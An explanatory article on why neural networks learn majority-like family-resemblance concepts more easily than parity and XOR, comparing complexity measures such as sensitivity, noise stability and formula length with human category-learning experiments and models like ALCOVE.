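# Why neural networks find some concepts easy and others hard: parity, XOR and family resemblance

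## What are parity-like and family-resemblance concepts?

Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, learn from examples, and they learn some rules far more readily than others. A network trained on labelled pictures soon separates birds from other animals, because most birds have wings, feathers and a beak, and each of those features is some evidence on its own. The same network may make no progress for a long time on a rule that takes one line to state, such as "answer yes if an odd number of these switches are on", because the position of any one switch is no evidence of the answer. Researchers in machine learning and psychology have studied this contrast since the 1960s, mostly on artificial tasks small enough that a person can list every possible input and check every claim by hand.

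In these tasks, a *feature* is a property of an input, usually coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent. A *Boolean concept* is a rule that sorts every combination of two-valued features into members and non-members. Two features have four combinations, and each combination can be a member or a non-member, so there are 16 possible concepts. Three features allow 256, and four allow 65,536.

### Rules about combinations

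Many hallways have one light and two switches, wired so that the light is on when the switches are in different positions. This rule is called *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when two features differ, while the *biconditional* is true when they match.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | XOR (do they differ?) | Biconditional (do they match?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
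| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last two columns have opposite signs in every row. Swapping the labels "member" and "non-member" turns XOR into the biconditional, so the two are the same problem. The biconditional column is the product of the two features.

Parity extends XOR to any number of features: the answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Multiplying all the features together gives parity, again up to a swap of labels. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, whatever the others are. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, wrote out the eight cases of three-feature parity and found that each feature value went with each answer exactly half the time. Thornton called this "statistically neutral". Someone who knows all the features but one also has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, because the answer still depends on the last one.

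In *k-sparse parity*, the answer is the parity of k of the n features, and the rest are irrelevant. The learner has to find which k matter. If three features out of twenty decide the answer, there are 1,140 possible trios.

Thornton argued that parity is an extreme case of something common, since with any rule that tests a relationship between inputs, such as whether two match, the information is in the combination rather than in the individual inputs. He also gave the main qualification, that in real examples of such a rule, single features usually carry some information about the answer. In his list of thirteen examples where the answer was the difference between two numbers, the answer was 1 in five, but in two of the three where the second number was 1. Single features are rarely completely uninformative outside puzzles, and results about parity apply to practical tasks only to the extent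 that the single features in those tasks are close to uninformative.

### Categories held together by resemblance

Most everyday categories are nothing like this. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things a word refers to need not all share any one feature. The activities people call games, for instance, may be linked by a *family resemblance*, an overlap of traits like the one among relatives, some of whom share a nose and others a walk. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) illustrates the idea with four items made up of the elements AB, BC, CD and DE. Neighboring items share an element, but no element appears in all four.

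Rosch and Mervis then looked for this structure in ordinary nouns. They took six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, chose twenty items from each, and asked 400 students to list the attributes of individual items. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Even these shared attributes often didn't distinguish the category from others, as with "you eat it" for fruit. Rosch and Mervis gave each item a higher score the more items shared its attributes. The ranking by this score closely matched people's ranking of how typical the items were, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two.

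A *family-resemblance concept* is a category whose members share most of a set of typical features, none of them required. Its Boolean model is *majority*, in which an object is a member if it has more than half of the features. The model is crude because it counts every feature equally, draws a sharp border where people see degrees of membership, and assumes that objects can be divided into separate yes-or-no attributes, which Rosch and Mervis conceded "may be an analytic myth". But it keeps the property that matters for learning, that every feature is partial evidence of membership. A guess based on any one feature is right 75% of the time when there are three features, about 69% when there are five, and 54% when there are 101. For parity, such a guess is right 50% of the time with any number of features from two upwards.

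### Six ways to sort eight objects

The smallest setting that contains both sorts of concept has three features. For example, eight objects can each be square or triangular, black or white, and large or small. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used sets like this to compare how hard people find different categories. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight objects as members of a category, but Houser (2024) explains in *A boundedly rational model for category learning* that only six are structurally distinct. "All the squares" and "all the small ones" have the same structure because a single feature defines each.

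| Type | An example of the members | Relevant features | Does a straight cut separate the groups? | Success of the best single feature | Groupings of this type among the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | the squares | 1 | yes | 100% | 6 |
| II | black squares and white triangles | 2 | no | 50% | 6 |
| III | the squares, but with the large white triangle in place of the small white square | 3 | no | 75% | 24 |
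| IV | objects with at least two of: square, black, large | 3 | yes | 75% | 8 |
| V | the squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | 3 | no | 75% | 24 |
| VI | objects with an odd number of: square, black, large | 3 | no | 50% | 2 |

*Relevant features* are those that can change whether an object is a member. If each feature is a direction in space, the eight objects sit at the corners of a cube. A straight cut is possible if a flat plane can pass between the members and the non-members.

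Type II is the biconditional of shape and colour, with size irrelevant, so it has the same structure as XOR. Type VI is three-way parity. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, describe a way to apply Type VI without counting. The learner remembers one object and its label, then gives the same label to any object that differs from it in two features and the opposite label to any that differs in one or three.

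Type IV is majority, but the table shows how similar it is to Types III and V. All three can be made from the four squares by replacing the small white one with a triangle. The large black triangle gives Type IV, the small white triangle gives Type V, and either of the other two gives Type III. In each case, "is it square?" classifies six of the eight objects correctly, which is why Houser describes all three types as a rule plus exceptions. The types differ in how much the other features help. In Type V, colour and size are useless on their own, while in Type III one of them is as useful as shape. In Type IV, shape, colour and size are each right 75% of the time, and adding up all three classifies every object correctly.

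### What one neuron can compute

An artificial neuron adds up evidence. It multiplies each input by a number, its *weight*, sums the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a *threshold*. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) illustrates the arithmetic with a seesaw that has seven places for pebbles. A pebble at place i has the weight i − 4, so pebbles left of the middle count against and pebbles right of it count in favour, and both count more the further out they are. The seesaw tips to the right if the total is above zero.

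A neuron that takes the features directly as input is the simplest form of the *perceptron*, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Its boundary between "on" and "off" is always a straight cut. It can represent Type I with a weight on shape alone. If present features count as 1 and absent ones as 0, it can represent Type IV with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5.

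No choice of weights gives XOR or the biconditional. The proof in Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) takes four lines. Suppose a neuron with weights a and b and threshold θ computed the biconditional. Then:

- with both features absent, the total is 0, and it must be above θ;
- with both present, the total is a + b, and it must be above θ;
- with only the first present, the total is a, and it must not be above θ;
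- with only the second present, the total is b, and it must not be above θ.

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b > 2θ. Adding the last two gives a + b ≤ 2θ. Both cannot hold.

The same argument applies to the coloured shapes. A black square and a white triangle have one black, one white, one square and one triangle between them, and so do a white square and a black triangle. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two pairs the same combined total, but in Type II the first pair are members and the second pair are not. The same conflict arises among the four large objects in Type VI. In Types III and V, the small white square and the large black triangle are both non-members, and together they have one of every feature value. The small black square and large white triangle, both members in Type III, also have one of every feature value between them, as do the large black square and small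 white triangle, both members in Type V. This conflict does not arise in Type IV, because there the large black triangle is a member.

Minsky and Papert also studied a more general perceptron, in which each piece of evidence can be any test on a limited group of features. Tests on pairs are enough for XOR. For the parity of n features, they proved that at least one test must depend on all n. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* illustrate the reason with a computer check on four features. In general, if a test ignores some feature, each object can be paired with the one that differs from it only in that feature. One object in each pair is odd and the other even, but the test gives the same result for both. Summed over all objects, the test therefore contributes equally to the odd and even ones. If every test ignores some feature, the weighted totals for the odd and even objects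 are also equal, so the odd objects cannot all lie above a threshold that no even object exceeds.

Many readers took the 1969 book as a judgment on all neural networks, and funding for the field shrank, though according to the lecture notes the decline had several causes. Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?* that the book had shown much less than its reputation suggested. It had exposed serious limits of one-layer networks.

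### Adding a hidden layer

A *hidden layer* is a set of neurons between the inputs and the output. XOR needs only two hidden neurons. Both add the two features, again coded as 1 or 0, with weights of 1. Neuron A has a threshold of 0.5, so it switches on if at least one feature is present. Neuron B has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only if both are present. The output neuron gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5, so it switches on only if exactly one feature is present.

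| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output neuron still makes only a straight cut, but it now cuts the space of A and B values, where "one feature present" has its own point. This design is the two-feature case of a parity scheme described in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). For n features, the scheme uses n hidden neurons. The first switches on when at least one feature is present, the second when at least two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. The chapter also describes a smaller XOR network with a single hidden neuron that detects "both present". Its output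 neuron adds the two features directly and subtracts twice the hidden neuron's value.

A network with enough hidden neurons can represent any Boolean concept, including parity. The difficulty of parity for a modern network must therefore come from how networks learn their weights.

### Representing a rule and finding it

Training sets a network's weights, starting from small random values. The *loss* measures how wrong the network's answers are. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of the squared differences between the desired and actual outputs. *Gradient descent* computes the slope of the loss for each weight, which shows whether a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This doesn't work with all-or-nothing neurons, because a slight change in a weight mostly changes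 nothing, so Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the hard threshold with a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Their method for computing all the slopes at once, by passing errors backwards from the output through the layers, is *backpropagation*.

If a single neuron can represent a rule, Rosenblatt's training procedure is certain to find suitable weights. Hidden layers remove that guarantee. The loss is then like a landscape with more than one valley, and gradient descent only goes downhill from where it starts, so it can end in a valley that isn't the lowest.

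Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks hundreds of times on XOR, the smallest parity problem, and all but two runs succeeded. Both failures happened in networks with two hidden neurons, the same number as in the table above. In the failed network whose weights they published, two of the four answers were right and the other two were stuck at 0.5, halfway between yes and no. After 6,587 passes through the examples, more training increased the weights without improving the answers. The researchers found that larger training steps would have gotten the network unstuck. Some set of weights would have let that network solve XOR, but gradient descent didn't reach it.

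Training can also miss a rule even when the loss falls almost to zero. Examples seldom cover every possible input, so several concepts may fit them equally well but differ on the remaining inputs. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner choose one of these concepts over the others. It can come from the network's architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure, and every learner that generalizes beyond its examples needs one.

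Thornton trained networks on fifteen of the sixteen cases of four-feature parity and tested them on the one he had left out. Only two concepts fit the fifteen cases, parity and a rule that differs from parity only on the missing case. He tried between 3 and 80 hidden neurons and counted only runs in which the network had learned the fifteen cases almost perfectly. The networks did much worse than chance on the sixteenth.

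Thornton attributed this to the missing case. In the full set, each feature value goes with "odd" four times and with "even" four times. When one case is left out, each of its four feature values goes with the wrong answer in four of the seven remaining cases that share that value. A learner that relies on single features therefore has four pieces of weak evidence about the missing case, all favoring the wrong answer. Four hidden neurons are enough to represent parity on these inputs using the counting scheme, and parity fitted every example the networks saw, but they still tended to learn the other rule.

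## In what sense is parity complex?

Mathematicians, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed many measures of complexity, and parity is among the simplest concepts by some of them and the most complex of all by others. Whether a preference for simple rules could explain Thornton's result therefore depends on the measure. It could not if the simpler rule is the one that is shorter to state, because parity takes one short sentence and the rule his networks tended to learn instead, parity with a single exception, takes a longer one.

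### Features, cuts and polynomials

The crudest measure is the number of relevant features, which doesn't distinguish parity from majority because every feature matters in both. The straight-cut test, or *linear separability*, does distinguish them. But its only results are pass and fail, and XOR and 21-feature parity both fail.

Polynomials allow finer comparisons. O'Donnell (2012) explains in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that every Boolean concept on features coded +1 and −1 equals exactly one polynomial in which no feature is squared. Let x₁ be +1 for squares, x₂ be +1 for black objects and x₃ be +1 for large ones. The polynomials below give +1 for the members listed in the previous section and −1 for everything else.

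| Type | Polynomial | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| I | x₁ | 1 |
| II | x₁x₂ | 2 |
| III | (x₁ + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₂x₃)/2 | 2 |
| IV | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 | 3 |
| V | (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 | 3 |
| VI | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 |

O'Donnell finds such a polynomial by writing a small polynomial for each of the eight objects, equal to the right answer for that object and to 0 for the other seven, and adding them up. Squares of features drop out because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. We can check the polynomial for Type IV. It equals (3 − 1)/2 = 1 when all three features are present, (1 + 1)/2 = 1 when two are present, and −1 when one or none is present.

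Each coefficient measures how much more often a product of features agrees with the answer than disagrees. In Type IV the coefficient of x₁ is ½, because shape agrees with the label for 75% of the objects and disagrees for 25%. Parity has only one term, the product of all its features, because no smaller group of features carries any information about the answer.

This assumes that all combinations of features are equally common. Suppose instead that two independent features are each present 90% of the time. They differ in 90% of cases when the first is absent, but in only 10% when it is present. The first feature alone predicts XOR with 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for always guessing that the two match.

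The *degree* of a concept is the largest number of features multiplied together in its polynomial. Parity on n features has degree n, the highest possible, but so does majority when n is odd. The two differ in the size of the coefficients on their long products. The squares of a concept's coefficients add up to 1, so each square is the share, or *weight*, of one product in the concept. Majority on 21 features has 65% of its weight on single features and 3% on the product of all 21, while parity has all its weight on that product.

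Degree also depends on the arithmetic. If features are 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 0, addition is XOR, and parity is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, with degree 1. Majority is more complex than parity by this measure. On three features it is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, with degree 2, and on 21 features it has degree 16.

### Counting edges

*Average sensitivity* is the number of single-feature flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. On the cube of eight objects, flipping a feature means moving along an edge. O'Donnell notes that the average sensitivity equals the number of features times the share of edges that join a member to a non-member. The six types have three features and a cube has 12 edges, so their average sensitivity is the number of such edges divided by four.

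Each of the four members has three edges, which makes 12 edge-ends. An edge between two members accounts for two of these, and every other edge-end belongs to an edge leading out of the group. In Type IV, the large black square is next to each of the other three members, and none of those three are next to each other. The three edges inside the group account for six edge-ends, so six edges lead out and the average sensitivity is 1.5.

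| Type | How the members are connected | Edges inside the group | Edges leading out | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | one face of the cube | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| II | two separate pairs | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| III | a chain of four | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| IV | one corner and its three neighbors | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| V | a chain of three and a single corner | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| VI | no two members are neighbors | 0 | 12 | 3 |

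Average sensitivity also equals the weighted average number of features per product, so the polynomials give the same numbers. In Type IV, each of the four products has a weight of ¼, so the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

With 21 features, flipping any one of them still changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is 21. For majority, a flip matters only if the other 20 features are split ten to ten. That happens in 184,756 of the 1,048,576 combinations of those 20 features, or 17.6%, so majority's average sensitivity is 21 times 17.6%, or about 3.7. The gap widens as the number of features, n, increases, because parity's sensitivity is n while majority's is roughly √(2n/π). At 2,101 features, majority's sensitivity is about 37, compared with 2,101 for parity.

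A concept with randomly assigned labels has an average sensitivity of about 10.5 on 21 features, because about half the edges join examples with different labels. Parity has a sensitivity of 21, which is about twice as high and the maximum possible.

By this measure, Thornton's networks did learn the simpler rule, even though parity with one exception takes longer to state than parity itself. Four features give 32 edges. In parity, every edge joins cases with different labels, so the average sensitivity is 4. Reversing the label of one case leaves 28 such edges and lowers the average to 3.5.

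### Flipping many features at once

*Noise stability* measures how much the answer tends to stay the same when many features may change at once. It compares the answer on a random input with the answer on a noisy copy, in which each feature is kept with probability ρ and otherwise redrawn at random. The noise stability is the average product of the two answers. It is 1 if the noise never changes the answer, and 0 if the old answer gives no information about the new one. It also equals the sum of the polynomial's weights after the weight of each product of k features is multiplied by ρᵏ. For parity on n features this sum is ρⁿ. For majority, O'Donnell shows that it approaches 1 − (2/π)arccos ρ as n grows.

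With ρ = 0.9, each feature flips with a probability of 5%. Parity on 21 features then has a noise stability of 0.11, and its answer changes about 45% of the time. For majority, the noise stability is 0.75 and the answer changes 12% of the time. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound that relates noise stability to average sensitivity. The chance of a changed answer is at most the flip rate times the average sensitivity. This bound is close when flips are very rare. At a flip rate of 5%, it is 19% for majority and more than 100% for parity, which makes it uninformative for parity.

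Noise stability also separates concepts with the same average sensitivity. Types III and IV both have an average sensitivity of 1.5, but Type III has a stability of (ρ + ρ²)/2 and Type IV has a stability of (3ρ + ρ³)/4, which is larger for any ρ between 0 and 1. Type IV is more stable because it has more of its weight on single features, which withstand noise best. Type V is more stable than Type II for the same reason. The order from most to least stable is I, IV, III, V, II, VI.

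Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, got the same order in a different way. They measured how uncertain the label remains, in bits, when a learner knows none, one, two or all of the features, and added up the four amounts. In Type II, the label is a coin flip (1 bit) whether the learner knows no features or one. Of the three possible pairs of features, one determines the label and the other two give no information about it, so the average uncertainty is 0.67 bits. The total is 2.67 bits, compared with 2.31 for Type IV and 3 for Type VI.

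They also calculated a version in which the learner knows the most useful features instead of an average selection. Type II then falls to 2, below Type IV, which stays at 2.31. XOR is therefore simpler than family resemblance for a learner who already knows which two features to look at, and more complex for one who doesn't. Type VI stays at 3 because no selection of features is better than the average.

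Earlier studies had found that transformers, the networks behind chatbots, favor rules of low average sensitivity. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, proposed noise stability as a better measure of simplicity for these networks than average sensitivity. One of their reasons is that networks work internally with continuous numbers, where noise has a natural equivalent but a single flip does not.

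Their other reason is precision. They used each measure to calculate an upper limit on the weight that four language models give to products of 15 or more inputs. For RoBERTa, the limit was 0.19 from average sensitivity and 0.02 from noise stability. For BERT, it was 0.04 and 0.02. The true weights may be lower than these limits, and noise stability doesn't always give the tighter limit. For majority on 21 features with ρ = 0.9, the true weight is 0.08, while average sensitivity gives a limit of 0.25 and noise stability gives 0.31.

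### The shortest formula

The psychologist Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000 that the complexity of a concept is the length of the shortest formula that defines it using AND, OR and NOT. The length is the number of *literals*, or mentions of a feature or its opposite. According to *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), Feldman found that people have more trouble learning concepts whose shortest formulas are longer.

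- **Type I:** square (1 literal).
- **Type II:** (black and square) or (white and triangle) (4).
- **Type III:** (black and square) or (white and large) (4).
- **Type IV:** (square and (black or large)) or (black and large) (5).
- **Type V:** (square and (black or large)) or (triangle and white and small) (6).
- **Type VI:** (square and ((black and large) or (white and small))) or (triangle and ((black and small) or (white and large))) (10).

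XOR has a shorter formula than majority here, even though its average sensitivity is higher. Feldman shortened formulas by rules of thumb, as Pape and colleagues point out, so the published lengths can be longer than the true minimum.

Formula length and sensitivity are still related. A formula's length is at least the square of the number of edges between members and non-members, divided by the product of the sizes of the two groups. Khrapchenko proved this in 1971, and the theorem appears in *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds*. When the groups are the same size, this minimum is the square of the average sensitivity. It is 4 for Type II, whose formula has exactly that length, and 9 for Type VI.

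A formula for parity on 21 features needs at least 21², or 441, literals. According to *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023), a standard construction needs at most 4n² literals for n features, which is 1,764 here. Such a formula is much longer than a one-sentence rule but far shorter than a list of the more than two million possible inputs.

The formula for parity becomes far longer if it must be an OR of ANDs, meaning a list of conditions any one of which makes the input a member. Suppose a condition did not mention some feature. Flipping that feature would leave the condition true but change the correct answer, so the condition would be wrong for one of the two inputs. Each condition must therefore mention all 21 features, so it covers only one input. Half of the 2²¹ inputs are members, so the list needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conditions. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues,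 2022) gives this argument for the reverse form, an AND of ORs, and traces the result to parity's high sensitivity.

This is the worst case for any concept, but majority is not much better, since it needs one condition for every set of 11 features, or 352,716 conditions. Both concepts are enormous under this requirement, so it can't explain why networks learn majority so much more easily than parity.

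The formula for parity becomes short again if it can build on intermediate results. Emdin and colleagues describe a way to do this with helper variables, where the first records the parity of the first two features, the next combines that result with the third feature, and so on. Each step takes at most four clauses, so 21 features need no more than 84. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of a similar contrast for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with n inputs. If the number of layers d is fixed, the number of gates must grow exponentially in n^(1/(d−1)), but if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of n, about 5n² gates are enough.

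If we add XOR to the basic operators, parity on 21 features becomes x₁ XOR x₂ XOR … XOR x₂₁, which mentions each feature once. No rule that depends on 21 features can be shorter. So the length of a formula depends as much on the choice of operators as on the concept, and no choice of operators is neutral.

### The shortest program

*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, in this case the full table of answers. It mostly avoids the dependence on operators, because a program in one general-purpose language can include a translator for another, so changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for large tables, but for the eight answers of a three-feature concept it can be longer than the rest of the program.

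A very short program can compute parity by counting the features present and checking whether the total is odd. A program of about the same length can compute majority by checking whether the total is above ten. Most concepts on 21 features have no program much shorter than their table of 2,097,152 answers. Measured by program length, parity and majority are both extremely simple.

No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use data compression instead. In *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) study which concepts networks with random weights compute. They write out each concept's answers as a string of bits and measure the string's complexity with a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method cuts the string into pieces, each of which copies the longest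 possible stretch from earlier in the string and adds one new bit. A string that needs fewer pieces counts as simpler.

Parity compresses very well. With the inputs in counting order, its answers begin 0110 1001 1001 0110. Each added feature doubles the string, and the new half is the old string with its two halves swapped. Each feature therefore adds at most two pieces to the compressed description, so 21 features need at most 42. Majority on 21 features needs fewer than 250, and a random string of the same length needs about 100,000.

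The stand-in is unreliable on small concepts. With the eight objects in the order that Pape and colleagues use, the six types need between three and five pieces, and Type V needs three, the same as Type I. Ranking the six types this way would mostly reflect the order in which the objects happen to be listed.

### The measures side by side

Parity is complex by average sensitivity and noise stability, and it isn't linearly separable. No concept needs a longer formula when the formula must be an OR of ANDs. Parity is simple by program length, by Lempel-Ziv compression, by polynomial degree in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and by formula length when XOR is a basic operator. The number of relevant features and the ordinary polynomial degree don't distinguish it from majority.

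The two sets of measures differ mostly in whether they take intermediate steps into account. A program can compute parity by keeping a running answer and reversing it for each feature that is present, so a program for 21 features is barely more complex than one for two. Sensitivity and noise stability depend only on the final answers, and parity's answer changes whenever any single feature changes. We therefore can't use the claim that networks prefer "simple" functions to predict anything about parity without specifying a measure of simplicity.

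| Measure | XOR (Type II) | Majority of 3 (Type IV) | Parity of 3 (Type VI) | Majority of 21 | Parity of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | 2 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Straight cut possible | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Degree | 2 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Degree when 1 + 1 = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.7 | 21 |
| Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 (higher is simpler) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
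| Literals in the shortest AND/OR/NOT formula | 4 | 5 | 10 | at least 121 | 441 to 1,764 |
| Conditions in an OR of ANDs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 352,716 | 1,048,576 |
| Lempel-Ziv pieces | 4 | 4 | 5 | under 250 | at most 42 |
| Shortest program | short | short | short | short | short |

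## Do networks learn small concepts in the same order as people?

The measures in the previous section disagree most about Type II, which is XOR with an irrelevant third feature. Noise stability ranks it fifth of the six types, behind family resemblance, while formula length ranks it ahead. Since 1961, psychologists have recorded how people learn the six types, and people usually learn Type II second.

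### The human order

In the experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, a person saw one object at a time, guessed its group and then learned the right answer. This continued until the person had sorted all eight objects correctly four times in a row. People made the fewest errors on Type I, more on Type II, more again on Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and the most on Type VI.

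Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, points out that the original sample was small. Robert Nosofsky and colleagues got the same order in 1994 with 120 people, each of whom learned two types. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, reproduce the average error rates over the first 240 trials: 2.0% for Type I, 5.7% for Type II (XOR), 10.2% for Type III, 11.2% for Type IV (family resemblance), 12.1% for Type V and 20.5% for Type VI. People made about half as many errors on XOR as on family resemblance. Kurtz notes that this gap was minimal during the first two passes through the eight objects and substantial from then on.

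The usual explanation counts the features a person must attend to, which is one for Type I, two for Type II and three for the rest. This doesn't explain why Type VI is harder than Types III, IV and V. The uncertainty measure by Pape and colleagues does, in the version where the learner knows which features are most useful. It ranks Type I as easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V tied, and Type VI as hardest, which is the human order. On this account, people find XOR easier than family resemblance because they pick out the two features that matter.

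### When people lose the advantage for XOR

People can easily pick out features like shape, colour and size. Kurtz argued that showing people objects that differ in these features is almost the same as showing them the lists of 0s and 1s that experimenters use. He repeated the comparison with patterned squares whose differences are less obvious, designed by the psychologist Bradley Love. Their borders are yellow or white, their texture is smooth or dotted, and some have a diagonal line. Kurtz gave 109 students up to 72 trials on Type I, II or IV, and considered the category mastered when a student completed a block of 12 trials without an error.

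In a second experiment he added two features, the colour and size of the square, and trained students on 24 of the 32 possible objects. XOR still depended on two features, so the other three were now irrelevant, while the family-resemblance category depended on all five. Another group learned family resemblance without the borderline cases, seeing only objects with at least four of the five features typical of their category.

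| Category | Correct answers during training | Students who mastered it |
|---|---|---|
| Three features: single-feature rule | 95% | 97% |
| Three features: XOR | 71% | 44% |
| Three features: family resemblance | 72% | 26% |
| Five features: single-feature rule | 93% | 93% |
| Five features: XOR | 73% | 50% |
| Five features: family resemblance | 68% | 11% |
| Five features: family resemblance, no borderline cases | 81% | 31% |

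With three features, neither difference between XOR and family resemblance was statistically significant. With five, significantly more students mastered XOR than ordinary family resemblance, but accuracy during training did not differ reliably. When family resemblance had no borderline cases, students made significantly fewer errors on it than on XOR, even though they had five features to attend to rather than two. These students also saw each object twice as often, because there were half as many objects, but that can't fully explain their advantage. They were already more accurate in their second block (81%) than the ordinary family-resemblance group was in its last (70%).

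The two columns of the table can give opposite results because XOR was nearly all or nothing. In the final test of the five-feature experiment, 80% of the XOR group scored either above 90% or below 65%, split about evenly between the two. People who discover the rule stop making mistakes, while those who don't do little better than guessing. With family resemblance, a learner can be mostly right for a long time. Training people until they are perfect, as the 1961 study did, therefore favors XOR more than counting errors over a short session does.

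The order also depends on the learner's goal. Kurtz describes an experiment by Love in which people rated how pleasant the patterned squares were, without trying to learn any categories. They picked up Type IV more easily than Type II, which was as hard for them as Type VI.

Simple shapes do not guarantee the classic result either. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, recruited people online and first used Love's squares, with 38 people per type. People made about as many errors on Type II as on Types III, IV and V, and higher pay made no difference. The researchers then switched to simple geometric figures and made people pass a quiz on the instructions before starting. Learning of Types I and IV closely matched the laboratory results, but people still found Type II harder than laboratory participants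 had. People seem to show the XOR advantage only when the features are easy to tell apart and they are working at the problem.

Rhesus monkeys do not show it at all. The psychologists J. David Smith, John Paul Minda and David Washburn reported in 2004 that monkeys, like people, found categories with a single relevant feature the easiest and those that required memorizing individual objects the hardest. Unlike people, they found XOR categories very difficult. One possible reason is that people test explicit hypotheses such as "black squares and white triangles", perhaps in words. *Categorization*, a 2016 review of research on animals, states that explicit cognition is not a salient feature of macaques, the group that includes rhesus monkeys, and that their frontal cortices are relatively smaller than ours. The all-or-nothing scores of Kurtz's students also fit hypothesis testing, though they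 don't prove it.

### Why a plain network has no such advantage

There is little reason to expect a network with one hidden layer, trained by backpropagation, to learn Type II before Type IV. In Type IV, each feature is some evidence on its own, so giving any of them more weight soon reduces the loss. In Type II, no single feature helps on its own. Size is irrelevant in Type II, which could make up for this, as it seems to for people, but a plain network has no single setting for how much size matters. Every hidden neuron has its own weight on size, and training has to shrink these weights or make them cancel one by one.

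The psychologist John Kruschke addressed this in 1992 with a network called ALCOVE. Each of its hidden neurons stands for one stored object and responds more strongly the more similar the current object is. For two-valued features, the response is

exp(−c(α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃)),

where dᵢ is 0 if feature i matches the stored object and 1 if it doesn't, αᵢ is the attention paid to that feature, and c sets how fast similarity falls. The output is a weighted sum of these responses. Gradient descent adjusts both the output weights and the three attention values. All the hidden neurons share the same attention values, so a single change can make the whole network ignore size.

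A simplified calculation shows how this affects XOR. Suppose each mismatched feature halves the similarity between two objects, and a group's score is the sum of the current object's similarities to the stored objects in that group. In Type II, a large black square scores 1.875 for the right group and 1.5 for the wrong one, a margin of 0.375. The margin is the same for all eight objects. In Type IV, the margin is 1.625 for the two most typical objects and 0.625 for the other six. So with equal attention to every feature, every object is easier to classify by family resemblance than by XOR.

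If attention to size falls to zero, large and small black squares become identical, and the margin in Type II rises to 0.5. Then moving that attention to shape and colour raises the margin to 0.84, which is higher than the margin for six of the eight objects in Type IV. Ignoring size doesn't work in Type IV, because a large black triangle, which is a member, would become indistinguishable from a small black one, which is not.

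ALCOVE reproduces the human order, and many psychologists took this as evidence that people learn categories by shifting attention. If so, XOR learners should attend more to the two relevant features, and a match on either one should then make two objects seem more alike. Kurtz tested this by having the students in his first experiment rate the similarity of all 28 pairs of objects. Among the XOR learners, the ratings correlated about equally with matches on each of the three features (0.45, 0.40 and 0.42), so the relevant features counted for no more than the irrelevant one. The ratings correlated more strongly (0.62) with whether a pair matched on both relevant features at once. Kurtz concluded that people recode the input into a new combined feature, which is closer to what a hidden layer does than to changing how much attention each feature gets. These correlations are imprecise because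 they are based on only 28 pairs.

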